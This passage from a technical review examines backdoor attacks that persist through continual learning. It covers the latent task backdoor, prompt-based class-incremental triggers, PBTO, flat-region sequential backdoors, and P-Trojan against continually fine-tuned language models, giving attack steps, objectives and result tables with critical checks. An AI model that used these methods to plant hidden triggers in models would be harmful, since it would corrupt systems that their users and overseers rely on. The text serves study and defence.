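The average success rates show that the triggers failed less completely. Under LwF, BadNets averaged 75%, the dynamic backdoor 74% and the clean-label backdoor 73%. If these averages cover all five stages of training, success over the last three must have averaged at least 55% to 58%, depending on the attack, even if it was 100% in the first two. The triggers evidently weakened a great deal, but a heat map for one image of a dog can't show how often they still worked on other images.

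Guo and colleagues conclude that existing backdoor attacks are ineffective in continual learning. Their comparison covers only LwF and DGR on one dataset, and LwF doesn't directly protect the trigger. The same test with EWC would have challenged the retention argument better.

### How much important neurons change

To make a backdoor last, Guo and colleagues looked for parts of the network that later training barely changes. They started with a small network of three hidden layers, trained on Split MNIST. The four regularisation-based learners generally changed less between tasks than the two replay-based ones. The average change was 3.93 for EWC, which uses regularisation, and 9.52 for A-GEM, which uses replay. Their measure adds up the changes within a layer before taking the size of the total, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In a sample of 49 neurons from the last hidden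 layer under LwF, a few hardly changed throughout training.

They then compared two groups of neurons in a network trained on Split CIFAR-10. After task 1, they selected 200 important neurons, using the same importance values as EWC, and another 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and those of the random neurons by 0.36. The standard deviations were 0.22 and 0.44, so the two groups overlap considerably. In a similar comparison using A-GEM, plotted in an appendix, the averages were 0.30 and 0.90. The important neurons were more stable in both cases, but the random neurons changed about seven times as much in the first comparison and only three times as much in the second.

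Guo and colleagues also measured how much the sets of neurons used by different tasks overlap. For each pair of tasks, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The largest overlap was 6.4%, between tasks 4 and 5. They take this as evidence that tasks rely on largely separate neurons, which would explain why the neurons important to one task stay stable during the next. But if each set contained the top 2% of neurons, the threshold used in their attack, two random sets would overlap by only about 1%, so an overlap of 6.4% would be low but still higher than chance.

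The most direct evidence comes from comparing triggers planted in important neurons with triggers planted in random ones. Guo and colleagues attacked task 1 of Split CIFAR-10 under A-GEM, with 20 random seeds. The loss on triggered images stayed low through all five tasks when the attacker used important neurons, but rose sharply from task 2 when the attacker used random ones. The attacker had the same access in both cases, so the choice of neurons is a likely cause of the difference. The result may not extend to class-incremental learners, where *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* reports that important neurons don't stay stable.

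### The blind task backdoor

Guo and colleagues propose two attacks. In the blind task backdoor, the attacker's altered training code adds triggers to some of the victim's images and computes

$$\ell_{\text{blind}}=L(x,y)+c\,L(x^+,y^+).$$

The left-hand term is the usual loss on clean images $x$ with true labels $y$, and the other is the loss on triggered images $x^+$ with the target label $y^+$. Triggered images are few, so the weight $c$ keeps the clean images from dominating training.

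The code also tries to stop the new task from damaging earlier ones. For each earlier task $j$, it allows the loss to rise by at most a tolerance $\tau$, set at 5% of the task's original loss:

$$\ell_j^{\text{new}}\le \ell_j^{\text{old}}+\tau .$$

To enforce this limit, the code adds penalties based on the excess:

$$\sum_j \nu_j\,\delta_j+\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_j\delta_j^2,\qquad \delta_j=\ell_j^{\text{new}}-\ell_j^{\text{old}}-\tau .$$

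The multipliers $\nu_j$ grow while a task exceeds its limit, and $\mu$ controls the squared penalty. The penalties should apply only when $\delta_j$ is positive, because otherwise the squared term would also penalize an improvement on an old task.

These equations show what the paper evidently intends, but the signs in its own versions are inconsistent. It writes the limit as $\tilde\ell_j\le\ell_j+\tau$ and the excess as $\delta=\ell_j-\tilde\ell_j-\tau$. The limit is right only if $\tilde\ell_j$ is the new loss, and the excess is right only if $\tilde\ell_j$ is the old loss. If the old loss is 1.00, the tolerance 0.05 and the new loss 1.20, the excess should be 0.15, but the paper's formula gives −0.25 when $\tilde\ell_j$ is the new loss. The squared penalty would then push the new loss towards 0.95 instead of keeping it below 1.05.

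The paper also uses one symbol, $\lambda$, for both $c$ and the multipliers $\nu_j$. Its algorithm starts $\lambda$ at zero and raises it only in response to earlier tasks. If the experiments had followed the algorithm literally, the backdoor loss would have had no weight during task 1, so they must have kept the two quantities separate. The algorithm would also need examples from earlier tasks to measure their losses, but a learner using EWC, SI or LwF has normally discarded them.

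In the blind attack, the victim runs the altered code for every task, so the attacker keeps planting the trigger. High success after the fifth task therefore isn't evidence that the trigger survives later training without further tampering. Li and colleagues left the blind attack out of their comparison with BadGCL because their own attacker can poison only the first task.

### The latent task backdoor

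The latent task backdoor does test persistence. The attacker controls the training of one task, after which the victim trains on the others with clean data and clean code. The attack has four steps:

1. Compute the importance of each neuron from clean data, using average squared gradients as in EWC.
2. Take the neurons above about the 98th percentile as candidates.
3. Select 70% of the candidates if the victim uses a regularisation-based learner, or 90% if the victim uses replay.
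4. Train on clean and triggered images while adding a fixed value, 0.5 in the experiments, to the weights of the selected neurons.

The attacker would prefer neurons that stay stable throughout later training, but can't observe later tasks. It instead picks neurons that are important to the current task, because Guo and colleagues found that these overlap substantially with the stable ones. They describe the value the attack adds as small, but if it is on the same scale as the weight changes above, it is ten times the average change of an important neuron and larger than the average change of a random one.

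The loss during the attacked task is

$$\ell_{\text{latent}}=L(x^+,y^+)+\text{ReLU}\big(L(x,y)-\varepsilon\big),\qquad \varepsilon=0.1\,L(x^+,y^+).$$

The backdoor loss always counts in full. The clean loss adds only the amount by which it exceeds a tolerance, set at a tenth of the backdoor loss, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Early in training, the backdoor loss might be 4 and the clean loss 0.3. The tolerance is then 0.4, so the clean images have no direct effect. Once the backdoor loss has fallen to 0.5, the tolerance is 0.05 and the same clean loss adds 0.25. The attacker thus plants the trigger first and enforces clean accuracy more strictly as the backdoor loss falls.

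This gives triggered images far more influence than ordinary poisoning does. If they made up 5% of the data in a normal training run, clean images would have 19 times their combined weight, whereas here each group's average loss can count equally.

An ordinary backdoor may depend on weights that clean images hardly use and that EWC barely protects. The latent attacker deliberately uses weights that are important to clean images, so when EWC protects those weights to preserve task 1, it also protects the trigger. A-GEM doesn't penalize changes to individual weights, but it tries to prevent updates that raise the loss on its stored examples, and changes to important weights would often do that.

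### Success and accuracy under the latent attack

Guo and colleagues tested the latent attack with six learners, three datasets and two networks. They planted a fixed trigger in 5% of the first task's images. Each cell below gives attack success in per cent, then clean accuracy without and with the attack.

| Network and learner | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, SI | 95; 99 → 92 | 93; 85 → 82 | 91; 79 → 76 |
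| Small, EWC | 93; 100 → 91 | 85; 90 → 80 | 91; 85 → 83 |
| Small, XdG | 94; 94 → 91 | 90; 83 → 82 | 88; 86 → 85 |
| Small, LwF | 91; 100 → 92 | 92; 89 → 85 | 84; 85 → 81 |
| Small, DGR | 92; 100 → 93 | 91; 22 → 26 | 94; 59 → 52 |
| Small, A-GEM | 91; 100 → 93 | 89; 88 → 81 | 89; 88 → 86 |
| ResNet18, SI | 93; 99 → 96 | 93; 87 → 86 | 90; 81 → 80 |
| ResNet18, EWC | 91; 100 → 92 | 89; 92 → 88 | 90; 86 → 82 |
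| ResNet18, XdG | 93; 94 → 91 | 92; 84 → 79 | 82; 86 → 78 |
| ResNet18, LwF | 91; 100 → 98 | 93; 93 → 91 | 90; 88 → 83 |
| ResNet18, DGR | 89; 100 → 91 | 91; 37 → 35 | 89; 64 → 63 |
| ResNet18, A-GEM | 90; 100 → 93 | 85; 89 → 85 | 93; 91 → 88 |

The latent attack's success rate was at least 90% in 26 of the 36 combinations, and its lowest was 82%. The blind attack's success rate ranged from 85% to 99%. It averaged 94%, compared with just over 90% for the latent attack, so tampering with every task added surprisingly little.

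The trigger's effect may fade more than the success rates show. The 90% for ResNet18 with LwF on Split CIFAR-10 matches a figure that Guo and colleagues elsewhere call an average over tasks. If the other rates are averages too, they include the high success right after the trigger was planted, and the final rates could be lower.

Clean accuracy fell by about four points on average and by up to ten. EWC's error rate on Split MNIST rose from almost zero to 8% or 9%, which a victim could notice. Guo and colleagues state that accuracy rose slightly for the replay learners on the small network, but their table shows an average fall of about four points.

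The trigger they describe, a 4×4 patch of pixels with value 0 in the bottom right corner, is also a problem. In the usual coding of MNIST, 0 is black and that corner is already black, so the patch would leave most Split MNIST images unchanged. A model couldn't both misclassify over 90% of those images and classify over 90% of them correctly. The researchers must have coded the pixels differently or described the trigger incorrectly.

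### High success on weak learners

A weak learner can produce a high success rate without a working backdoor. Suppose there are $K$ equally common classes and the model's clean accuracy is $a$. The largest possible share of images from other classes that it labels as the target class, with no trigger present, is

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,(1-a).$$

With ten classes and 22% accuracy, DGR on Permuted MNIST could in principle mislabel 87% of images from the other classes as the target class. This would happen if the model recognised every image of the target class and all its errors went to that class. The attack's 91% success is therefore weak evidence that the trigger worked. Errors would rarely be so one-sided, but the table has no clean-model control to rule this out.

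DGR's result on Split CIFAR-10 may be even weaker evidence that the trigger worked. If the small network chose between the two classes of each task, its 52% accuracy under attack was close to guessing. A model that almost always answered with the target class would have about the same accuracy. By the formula, the network could have labeled 96% of the other images as the target class without a trigger, which is more than the reported attack success rate of 94%.

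The better learners pass this test. With EWC, ResNet18 and Split CIFAR-10, clean accuracy under attack was 82%, so even with only two classes, at most 36% of the images from outside the target class could have been assigned to it without a trigger. The attack success rate was 90%, so the trigger must have accounted for at least 54 percentage points.

### Other triggers and other starting tasks

Guo and colleagues also tried the latent attack with triggers that are harder to learn. One was a dynamic trigger, a 5×5 patch of random pixels placed at random positions in 15% of the first task's images. With ResNet18 on Split CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was two points lower under DGR and five points lower under LwF than with the fixed trigger.

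The physical trigger was an orange ball placed beside the photographed objects. In a test set of only 200 photographs, the attack succeeded on 86% under LwF and 82% under DGR. Clean accuracy was about one point lower than with the fixed trigger. The attacker also taught the model to label birds, cars and dogs as cats. In the usual class order, these classes belong to three different tasks, so the attacker seems to have needed more than the first task's data.

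A text experiment used BERT, a pre-trained language model, with XdG on ten tasks of two discussion topics each. The attacker added the name of the baseball player Ray Lankford to 10% of the hockey posts and labelled them as baseball. The attack's success rate averaged 93.4% over the ten tasks and was lowest after the last one, at 85%. Because a baseball player's name is real evidence that a post is about baseball, a clean model might also change its answer when the name is added, so this trigger especially needs a control test on a clean model.

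Finally, Guo and colleagues changed the task in which the attacker plants the trigger, using ResNet18.

| Learner and dataset | Attack success | Average loss of success per later task |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, Split MNIST | 89% to 99% | under 2 points |
| EWC, Permuted MNIST | 81% to 97% | under 1.4 points |
| A-GEM, Split MNIST | 94% to 98% | under 0.8 points |
| A-GEM, Permuted MNIST | 89% to 93% | 0.8 points |

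The starting task made little difference, and the trigger faded slowly. But at 1.4 points per task, a backdoor planted in the first of ten tasks would still lose almost 13 points. The A-GEM ranges are also inconsistent with the main results, although the setup appears to be the same. In the main results, planting the trigger in task 1 gave success rates of 90% on Split MNIST and 85% on Permuted MNIST, both below the ranges here.

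### Weaker results outside the original experiments

Lin and colleagues tested the latent backdoor and BadNets on four other learners that store old examples. The table gives attack success in per cent.

| Learner | CIFAR-10, BadNets | CIFAR-10, latent | CIFAR-100, BadNets | CIFAR-100, latent | Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | Tiny ImageNet, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 13.1 | 9.2 | 45.1 | 31.0 | 28.2 | 35.1 |
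| DER++ | 33.6 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 22.1 | 29.8 |
| ER-ACE | 52.1 | 25.4 | 0.8 | 11.2 | 1.0 | 68.1 |
| GEM | 47.2 | 18.2 | 2.5 | 14.5 | 2.9 | 20.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the latent backdoor succeeded on only 9% to 25% of triggered images and did worse than BadNets against every learner. It usually did better than BadNets on the larger datasets, but its success rate peaked at 68%, with ER-ACE on Tiny ImageNet. The attack was not very stealthy in that case, because clean accuracy fell from 65% to 37%.

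These results don't directly contradict the original ones. Lin and colleagues used different learners, ran each experiment once and worked in a setting where every task may contain poison. They may also have adapted the attack imperfectly. But the latent attack's results were also mixed in the BadGCL experiments on graphs, and the success rates of about 90% come only from Guo and colleagues' own experiments.

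### Attackers who control code or training

A 90% success rate here doesn't show that backdoors are easier than forced forgetting, even though many forgetting attacks have smaller effects, because the attackers have different amounts of control. PACOL's attacker alters a few per cent of the training data and can't choose how the victim trains. The blind attacker changes the victim's code for every task. The latent attacker chooses the loss and edits the weights for a whole task. Someone with that much control could also force forgetting more directly, for instance by training on flipped labels with a high weight.

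The same difference in access affects the comparison with BadNets, whose attacker only alters data. The gap between 75% and 90% under LwF reflects the benefits of both using important neurons and controlling training. The experiment with random neurons separates the two and supports the claim that the choice of neurons matters. BadGCL shows that, on graphs, an attacker can sometimes make a backdoor last by altering only the first task's data.

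The latent attack also depends on what the victim receives along with the weights. A developer who downloads only the weights lacks EWC's importance values, A-GEM's stored examples and DGR's generator, and might just fine-tune the model. Guo and colleagues didn't include plain sequential training among their six learners, so their experiments don't show whether the latent backdoor would survive the kind of updating that erased the simpler triggers of Li, Bhagoji and colleagues.

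## Triggers in class-incremental, prompt-based and fine-tuned models

The most ambitious backdoor is a single trigger that sends inputs of every class, old or new, to the target class at any later time. Testing for one requires a separate success rate for each class $c$. If $s$ is the poisoned task and $\hat y_t$ the model's answer after task $t$, that rate is

$$\text{ASR}_{t,c}=P\big(\hat y_t(x^+)=y^\star\mid y=c\big),$$

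and the attacker wants it to be high for every $t\ge s$ and every class $c\ne y^\star$ that the model knows at that point. Most papers report only an average over classes, which can hide failures. With 200 equally common classes, a 97% average is compatible with complete failure on five of them.

### How far one poisoned task reaches

Zhong and colleagues measured how a trigger's effect spreads between tasks. They trained learners on ten tasks of Permuted MNIST and poisoned either the first task or the last. The largest attack added 3,000 poisoned images to a task of 60,000. Accuracy on triggered images from that task fell almost to zero, and it also fell on tasks the attacker had not poisoned.

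The backdoor had a stronger effect on tasks learned after the poisoned task than on those learned before it. When the attacker poisoned the first task, DGR failed on nearly all triggered images from the nine later tasks. When the attacker poisoned the last task, DGR's accuracy on triggered images from the earlier tasks fell by only about 30%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a network poisoned early learns to rely on the trigger, and its protection against forgetting then preserves that response. In their account, a network poisoned late has already learned to classify the old digits by shape, and the same protection preserves this knowledge, which weakens the trigger's effect.

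The result for the last task is also relevant to Umer and Polikar's untested claim that replay resists an attacker who marks only current-task images. Zhong and colleagues' attacker marked only those images, and DGR partly resisted the attack.

DGR's generator may help spread the trigger to new classes. After the attacker poisoned the first task of Split MNIST (only 0s and 1s), the generator later produced 2s and 3s with the checkerboard trigger. If the old solver responds to the trigger when it labels these images, replay creates poisoned examples of digits that the attacker never had. The generator's output fits Kang and colleagues' finding that generators reproduce fixed triggers well.

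Even 0.1% poison, or 60 images, made every learner noticeably worse on triggered images, although the damage was consistently large only above about 1%. An attacker can also divide the poison between tasks. Poisoning 1% of each of tasks 2, 5 and 8 worked about as well as poisoning 5% of a single task, and took 1,800 poisoned images instead of 3,000. The poisoned training images could even carry different strips of the checkerboard, as long as the attacker used the whole pattern at test time.

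### Lasting on digits, fading on photographs

These results seem to conflict with reports that ordinary triggers fade, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| Study | Data | Learners | Clean updates after the poison | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Permuted MNIST | Eleven, of all types | Nine tasks | Large drop in accuracy |
| Zhong and colleagues | Split CIFAR-10 | Four that use replay | Four tasks | Smaller drop |
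| Guo and colleagues | Split CIFAR-10 | LwF and DGR | Four tasks | Fades |
| Li, Bhagoji and colleagues | Gradually changing MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Plain fine-tuning | Up to 15 updates | Fades |

Poor memory probably explains much of the smaller drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most of these learners retain Permuted MNIST well but perform poorly on CIFAR-10 even without an attack, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that the learners forget the trigger along with the rest of their training. The researchers predict that better learners will be more vulnerable on photographs. The smaller drop could also be a floor effect, since a model with low clean accuracy has less accuracy to lose.

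The two studies also measure the attacker's success differently. Zhong and colleagues count any wrong answer, while Guo and colleagues require the target class. A weakened trigger that still causes errors would count only under the first measure. The 0.1% result therefore shows how little poison can disrupt a learner with a good memory on simple images, but not that 60 poisoned photographs would make a model give every class the same label.

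### Prompt-based learners and the attacker who supplies one class

Nguyen and colleagues tested the full attack on prompt-based learners, which start from a large pretrained image network, freeze its weights, and train only a classifier and a pool of prompts. Prompts are learned vectors that enter the network together with the image's features. In L2P, the first method of this kind, each prompt has a key. The frozen network converts an image into a query, and the learner selects the prompts whose keys are most similar to the query. The learner stores no old images, which is useful when the data are private.

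In this attack, a different supplier provides the images for each class, and one supplier is malicious. The attacker supplies the target class, has no access to the model or the other classes, and leaves all labels correct. The attacker adds a faint pattern to at most 25 images, changing no pixel by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and triples the pattern's strength at test time.

Twenty-five images are about 0.1% of ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 kinds of object, and 0.5% of CUB200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species. But they are a large share of what the attacker supplies, since by these figures they make up about a fifth of an average ImageNet-R class and nearly all of an average CUB200 class.

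#### Transfer to unseen classes

The attacker has to design a trigger that works on images it doesn't have, including images of classes that will arrive later. It trains a substitute L2P learner on a public dataset, TinyImageNet, and uses that learner to optimise the trigger. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this works because the trigger controls which prompts the learner selects. If the trigger activates prompts that lead to the target class, the image's real class matters less.

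In one attacked learner, triggered images consistently matched prompt 2 best, while clean images matched it least. This might also help the backdoor survive, because clean images from later tasks would rarely select that prompt and so rarely change it during training. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The choice of substitute data had little effect on attack success. On CUB200, the success rate was at least 99.9% against four learners, whether the attacker used TinyImageNet or CIFAR-100.

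#### Resilience to later updates

The attacker also simulates the victim's future training:

1. Train the substitute's prompts on part of the public data and the target-class images.
2. Optimise the trigger so that the substitute assigns triggered images to the target class.
3. Continue training the prompts on the rest of the public data.
4. Alternate between updating the prompts for one epoch and optimising the trigger for 20 rounds, and repeat this cycle five or ten times.

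The trigger must therefore work on a model as it changes, not just on a single snapshot. Narcissus, an earlier clean-label attack that omits this simulation, worked at first but weakened as training continued. Against L2P on CUB200, it averaged about 14%, compared with 99.96% for the new attack. The two attacks also use different loss functions, so the simulation may not explain the whole gap. Running more cycles didn't consistently help.

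#### A learned trigger instead of adversarial noise

Nguyen and colleagues blame the usual softmax loss for the triggers that also fooled clean models. This loss depends on the target's score relative to all the others, so they replace it with one that scores each class separately. If $s_\star$ is the target's score, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{softmax}}}{\partial s_\star}=\frac{e^{s_\star}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}-1,\qquad
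\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{separate}}}{\partial s_\star}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_\star}}-1 .$$

Suppose there are 200 classes, the target's score is 3 and every other score is 0. Softmax gives the target a probability of only 9%, so the derivative is −0.91 and the optimiser keeps raising the score. The separate loss already gives it 95%, so the derivative is −0.05 and the optimiser almost stops raising the score. The trigger produced with the separate loss is therefore too weak to dominate a clean model's predictions, but a model trained on the poisoned images learns to respond to it.

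Adversarial noise may also be less durable. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) reports that existing adversarial examples often fail after a class-incremental model learns new classes.

### Success across learners and longer sequences

The next table gives attack success, then clean accuracy, as percentages averaged over all tasks at the end of training. The target class came from the first task. CODA-Prompt, HiDe-Prompt and the other methods are variants of the same approach. A dash marks a combination that Nguyen and colleagues didn't report.

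| Learner | ImageNet-R, 5 tasks | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | ImageNet-R, 20 tasks | CUB200, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8; 64.3 | 99.6; 62.4 | 98.2; 60.5 | 100.0; 74.7 |
| DualPrompt | 99.6; 70.7 | 99.3; 69.2 | 96.2; 66.0 | 99.9; 82.6 |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2; 74.2 | 96.6; 72.9 | 71.3; 70.9 | – |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7; 74.9 | 94.7; 72.0 | 93.8; 70.9 | – |
| L2P-PGP | 99.3; 64.4 | 99.4; 61.7 | 98.8; 60.7 | 100.0; 75.0 |
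| DualPrompt-PGP | 99.8; 70.8 | 99.2; 69.2 | 97.0; 66.3 | 99.9; 82.5 |

The attack was hard to detect from clean accuracy, which never fell more than about one point below that of an unattacked learner. Five poisoned images were enough for 92% success against L2P on the ten-task version of ImageNet-R.

After 19 further tasks, the attack's average success rate was above 96% against four of the learners, so the trigger is unlikely to have failed often on the newer classes. This is strong evidence that one trigger can affect classes learned long after the poisoning. The trigger also works on older classes, since its success rate against L2P stayed above 99% when the target class came from the last of ten tasks.

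CODA-Prompt was the exception. It uses a weighted mixture of all its prompts instead of selecting a few, so clean prompts still influence the answer on triggered images. Its 71% after 20 tasks suggests the attack depends partly on how L2P selects prompts, which the attacker's substitute copies.

The frozen network also gives the attacker an advantage that most continual learners don't, because later tasks can change the prompts and the classifier but not the layers that detect the trigger. An attacker might instead tamper with the pretrained network. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues study this for class-incremental learning in *Incremental Learning, Incremental Backdoor Threats*. They note that earlier backdoors in pretrained models become less effective when the attacker doesn't know the later tasks or data.

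### PBTO: shallow layers instead of important neurons

When later tasks can change the whole network, the attacker has to find something in it that stays stable. Guo and colleagues' latent task backdoor uses neurons that are important to the poisoned task. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring*, presented at ICML 2026, argues that the most advanced earlier attack assumes such neurons will stay stable, and that this assumption fails in class-incremental learning.

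This is plausibly because a class-incremental model has to tell new classes from old ones, so learning dogs may require changing the neurons that previously identified cats. Early layers usually respond to simpler features, such as edges and textures, which remain useful for new classes. The paper reports that class-incremental models preserve task knowledge in structures within these early layers.

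Its attack, PBTO, trains a substitute model on a series of stand-in tasks and saves the parameters along the way. It then optimises one trigger to work at every saved stage and ties the trigger's internal representation to the shallow layers. If $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ are the saved parameters, the description corresponds to an objective of the form

$$\min_\delta\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal L\big(f_{\theta_k}(x+\delta),\,y^\star\big)+\gamma\,R_{\text{shallow}}(\delta).$$

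The sum makes the trigger work throughout the simulated training, and $R_{\text{shallow}}$ is the term that anchors it in the early layers. Nguyen and colleagues' attacker also optimises the trigger on a substitute model that changes, but updates a single model during the optimisation instead of using a series of saved models.

The paper's abstract reports that PBTO has a high final success rate on every benchmark and that representative earlier attacks decline substantially, but it gives no percentages. The claim about unstable neurons fits the latent backdoor's weak class-incremental results on graphs. However, a trigger optimised to work on a whole series of models might also work on a clean one, so a clean-model control is especially important for PBTO.

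The paper calls PBTO the first persistent, targeted backdoor in class-incremental learning. That claim is too broad, because Nguyen and colleagues had published a targeted attack on class-incremental learners in April 2025 that had high success after as many as 20 tasks. It might still hold for learners that update the whole network.

### Flat loss regions and ordinary fine-tuning

An attacker can also make a backdoor last by choosing parameters from which fine-tuning can't easily remove it. Pham and colleagues assume the attacker controls all training before release. In their method, sequential backdoor learning, the attacker first trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, then continues on clean data alone, using a small learning rate and a continual-learning method such as EWC to preserve the backdoor.

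The first step also looks for a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the parameters make little difference. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which reduces the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current parameters:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\mathcal L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

Near a minimum, moving a distance $d$ in a direction with curvature $h$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12hd^2$. If fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.5, the backdoor loss rises by 1.25 when the curvature is 10, but by only 0.0125 when it is 0.1.

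The second step trains the backdoored model on clean data, so the victim's clean data should later produce smaller gradients. This is meant to reduce how much fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Pham and colleagues measured gradients early in fine-tuning and found them much smaller than those of a conventionally backdoored model.

They tested the two ingredients separately, using a BadNets trigger in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The victim fine-tuned the released model for 50 epochs with a learning rate of 0.01. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

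| Attacker's training | At release | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 99.6 | 1.8 |
| Conventional, flat region | 100 | 3.1 |
| Two steps with EWC | 100 | 40.5 |
| Two steps with EWC, flat region | 100 | 100 |

Neither component worked well enough alone. The full method raised the attack's success rate after fine-tuning from 3% to 100% on a set of German traffic signs, and from 10% to 77% on ten classes of ImageNet photographs.

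In another experiment, the attacker raised the learning rate in the clean second step to 0.01. Attack success at the end of that step was 7% with plain training and 82% with EWC, which supports the argument that protection against forgetting preserves triggers. But the attacker ran EWC and had poisoned 10% of the training data, whereas a victim might calculate importance from clean data. EWC also lowered clean accuracy from 90% to 85%.

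These experiments involve one round of fine-tuning on the same classes, with no new tasks. They also don't show how the backdoor would respond to much larger updates, such as those that removed most of Li, Bhagoji and colleagues' backdoors.

### Language models after two updates

So far, few studies have examined triggers in language models that learn several tasks in succession. The two most relevant use models with at most 7 billion parameters and only two later updates.

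*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tests models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The model should classify film reviews as positive or negative, but the attacker trains it to answer "sorry, I cannot answer that" whenever a short string of tokens follows the review. The owner fine-tunes the released model first on clean reviews, then on programming and mathematics problems with clean reviews mixed in. The table gives the attack success rate on reviews, in per cent.

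| Model | Attack | At release | After clean reviews | After code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Rare-token trigger | 100 | 70 | under 30 |
| | Trigger optimised for initial success | 100 | 91 | 15 |
| | Direct weight editing | 69 | 48 | 51 |
| | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| LLaMA3.2, 1B | Rare-token trigger | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| | Trigger optimised for initial success | 100 | 77 | 29 |
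| | Direct weight editing | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Rare-token trigger | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| | Trigger optimised for initial success | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| | Direct weight editing | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ordinary triggers faded here too. On the 1.5B model, the trigger optimised for success at release fell from 100% success to 4% after the first update. Weight editing was durable on the two larger models, but it worked only about half the time from the start. Despite this, a persistence score that divides final success by initial success would make weight editing look almost perfect.

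P-Trojan, the paper's own attack, chooses trigger tokens so that learning the backdoor and learning the clean task produce similar gradients. Clean training should therefore reinforce the trigger, whereas forced forgetting uses new data whose gradient opposes the old task's. To keep the search manageable, the attacker compares gradients only at the final layer's token representations. The gradients' cosine similarity was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the rare-token trigger.

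The paper also derives a limit on how far the backdoor loss $\mathcal L_b$ can rise after an update of size at most $\Delta$:

$$\mathcal L_b(\theta+\delta\theta)\le\mathcal L_b(\theta)+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2-\upsilon G\Delta\cos(g_b,g_c),$$

where $g_b$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of the backdoor and clean losses, and $\beta$, $\upsilon$ and $G$ are positive constants. The paper concludes that the loss can't rise if the gradients align perfectly. That follows only if $\Delta\le 2\upsilon G/\beta$, because for larger updates the squared term outweighs the benefit of alignment. The derivation also assumes that the update doesn't make the model worse at the clean task.

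Li and colleagues make a related argument for BadGCL, their attack on graph learners. Their bound limits the backdoor loss to the original clean loss on the first task plus the increase the learner permits, provided the attacker prepares the trigger well and later updates change the parameters only slightly. Under these conditions, a learner that preserves the first task also preserves the trigger. The assumption of small parameter changes is less safe for replay, which protects performance on old examples without directly limiting how far the weights move.

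After both updates, the 1.5B model attacked with P-Trojan solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor, so an owner might notice the damage. The paper gives no success rate for the optimised triggers on clean models. It measures success only on the task the attacker originally targeted, so it doesn't show whether the trigger would also work on the programming or mathematics problems the model learned later.

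### A trigger that harms one group

In *Anchoring Bias*, Luo and Shu (2026) study larger models that process both images and text. Their trigger combines a change to the image with added text and is meant to cause wrong answers for one sex but not the other. The attacker groups the internal representations of triggered inputs from the targeted sex into a compact cluster, then optimises the trigger against simulated later updates.

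The main tests use the 7B LLaVA model and two later updates with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Each cell gives the accuracy gap between the sexes on triggered inputs, in percentage points, at release and after each update. TrojFair and BadFair are earlier attacks that don't account for later training.

| Attack | Skin images | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
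| Luo and Shu | 49.2 → 30.0 → 30.9 | 22.7 → 17.0 → 14.4 |
| TrojFair | 64.3 → 16.2 → 8.8 | 34.1 → 10.8 → 5.7 |
| BadFair | 55.7 → 9.5 → 6.4 | 32.1 → 6.3 → 2.6 |

The prepared trigger lasted better but still weakened considerably. At release, it lowered accuracy on skin images of women by 73 points compared with clean images. After two updates, the drop was 34 points. The accuracy gap between the sexes understates how much the trigger weakened, because the trigger initially lowered accuracy for men too, an effect that later disappeared.

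Luo and Shu write that they poisoned 10% of the training data "at each stage". If this included the victim's updates, the experiment would measure repeated poisoning instead of persistence. Clean updates seem more likely, since the attacker has no access to the victim's data and the older triggers would probably not have faded so much if each update had contained poisoned data.

### Replay can strengthen the trigger

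The P-Trojan experiments suggest that replaying clean examples can strengthen the backdoor in a poisoned pretrained model. Mixing clean film reviews into the 1.5B model's second update raised final attack success from 67% to 100%, although none of the reviews contained the trigger. The gradient argument predicts this, because training on the clean task also reduces the backdoor loss.

Luo and Shu also report that replay strengthened their trigger. On skin images, the final gap was 71 points when the learner stored 25% of earlier data, compared with 58 to 69 points for three methods without replay. But their main results for the same model, dataset and methods show gaps of only 28 to 33 points. This discrepancy is unexplained, so the P-Trojan comparison is better evidence that replay can preserve a trigger, though it covers only one model and one kind of attack.

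## Defences against each kind of attack

Methods that protect a model's old knowledge can also protect a planted trigger, so a defender needs methods aimed at the attacks themselves. Different attacks leave different evidence:

| Attack | Clean accuracy on earlier tasks | New training data | Inputs after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Falls | Old-task images with false labels | Normal |
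| PACOL and BrainWash | Falls | Altered images with correct labels | Normal |
| Single-task corruption | Falls in some learners | Blur or noise on all images in a task or in half its classes | Normal |
| Poisoned generative replay | Falls during the next task | Varying triggers, many with false labels | Normal |
| Backdoor planted through data | Little change | A few images with the trigger | Trigger present |
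| Latent task backdoor | Small fall | Clean once the attacker has left | Trigger present |

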